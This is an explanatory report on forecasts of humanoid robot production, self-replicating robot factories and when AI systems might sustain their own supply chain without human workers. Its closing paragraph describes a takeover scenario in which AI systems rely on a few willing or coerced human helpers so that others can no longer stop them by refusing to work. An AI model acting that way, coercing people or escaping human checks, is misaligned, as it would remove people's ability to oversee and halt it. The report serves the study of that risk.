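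Production of humanoid robots has recently doubled every six months. If that continued, makers would produce around 75 million humanoids in 2031. Denain and Rivière consider this projection highly speculative because production started from a tiny base and most buyers want humanoids for research or publicity.

They therefore estimate how many humanoid robots makers could produce if robots became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027 and demand suddenly soared. They think makers could clearly produce 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030. They call 5 to 10 million plausible, and say that more than 15 million would need unusual luck. They assume that money is no obstacle and that ordinary human managers and workers run the factories, and they leave out any contribution from robots that build other robots.

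Components are one limit on this growth. A humanoid's joints need reducers, sets of gears that trade a motor's speed for turning force. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a fairly simple humanoid needs six, so current output could supply at most 500,000 humanoids a year, with none left for other uses. Construction time is another limit, since new factories take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West.

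Binder's estimate includes robots that build robots. Binder assumes that AI can do all human cognitive work, including controlling machines, at a competitive cost. Binder uses American data on what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017 to calculate that the physical output of a fully automated economy could double about once a year. At that rate, it would grow about a thousandfold in ten years.

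Growth is much slower today because people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Extra factories would be of little use without workers, but if factories could also make the workers, owners would have a reason to reinvest far more. Binder estimates that an economy reinvesting only half its output would still double every 20 months. Growth would also be slower at first, with electricity generation taking about four years to double the first time. *The industrial explosion* uses other methods and reaches a similar figure, tentatively estimating that robots able to build more robots could double in number in about a year. The most recent doubling in the number of robots took six years.

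Binder's calculation assumes no new science, and the technology of 2017 was designed around human workers, so the true rate could be higher. But the result depends on automating essentially every task. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 tasks could do the remaining one. This is a good answer for economic growth, but an economy that needs people for a twentieth of its tasks would still stop if they all died, however large it had grown.

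Lee gives a more sceptical answer based on how slowly earlier robots spread. In about 2020, Lee watched Starship's small delivery robots carry lunches around a university and expected them to be everywhere soon. Six years later, the company was much bigger, but its robots were still not everywhere. Lee thinks that once there is a working humanoid with human abilities, it would take another 10 to 20 years to get to 100 million or more that are affordable and easy to repair.

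Repairs matter because the number of robots at work depends on how long each one lasts:

robots at work = robots produced per year × working life in years

Denain and Rivière think that production of up to 3 million humanoid robots a year is clearly achievable. At the top rate, 15 million robots would eventually be working at any time if each lasted five years, but only about 58,000 if each broke down beyond repair after a week.

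Lee also expects that it will stay cheaper to have simple machines do 95 to 99 percent of a job and a person do the rest. These people would have to be spread around the world, because a mine in Chile needs someone there. Much of what workers know is also not written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the chip factories, even with the machines and textbooks intact.

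Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on this kind of knowledge, and that more intelligent systems could work out the rest by trial and error. Cotra suspects that software holds humanoid robots back more than their bodies do, and thinks AI might also develop a new technology that makes robots unnecessary. Lee accepts that enough intelligence would probably find a way, but thinks it could take decades.

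Their forecasts differ accordingly. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 percent within 20 years, with a median estimate of 50 years and a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens. The current state of household robots supports Lee's forecast, while the speed at which general-purpose models have learned to program robots supports Cotra's. Neither is much help in estimating how long it would take to automate a mine or a chip factory.

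Both say evidence from the next few years could change their minds. Lee will watch how many humanoid robots there are, how much they cost and how easily they can be repaired. Cotra wants somebody to map the whole supply chain for AI and count how many people it needs, then repeat the count as automation spreads. The danger would increase well before the count reached zero. If AI systems needed only a few thousand people, they could rely on a small group of willing or coerced helpers, and everyone else could no longer stop them by refusing to work.
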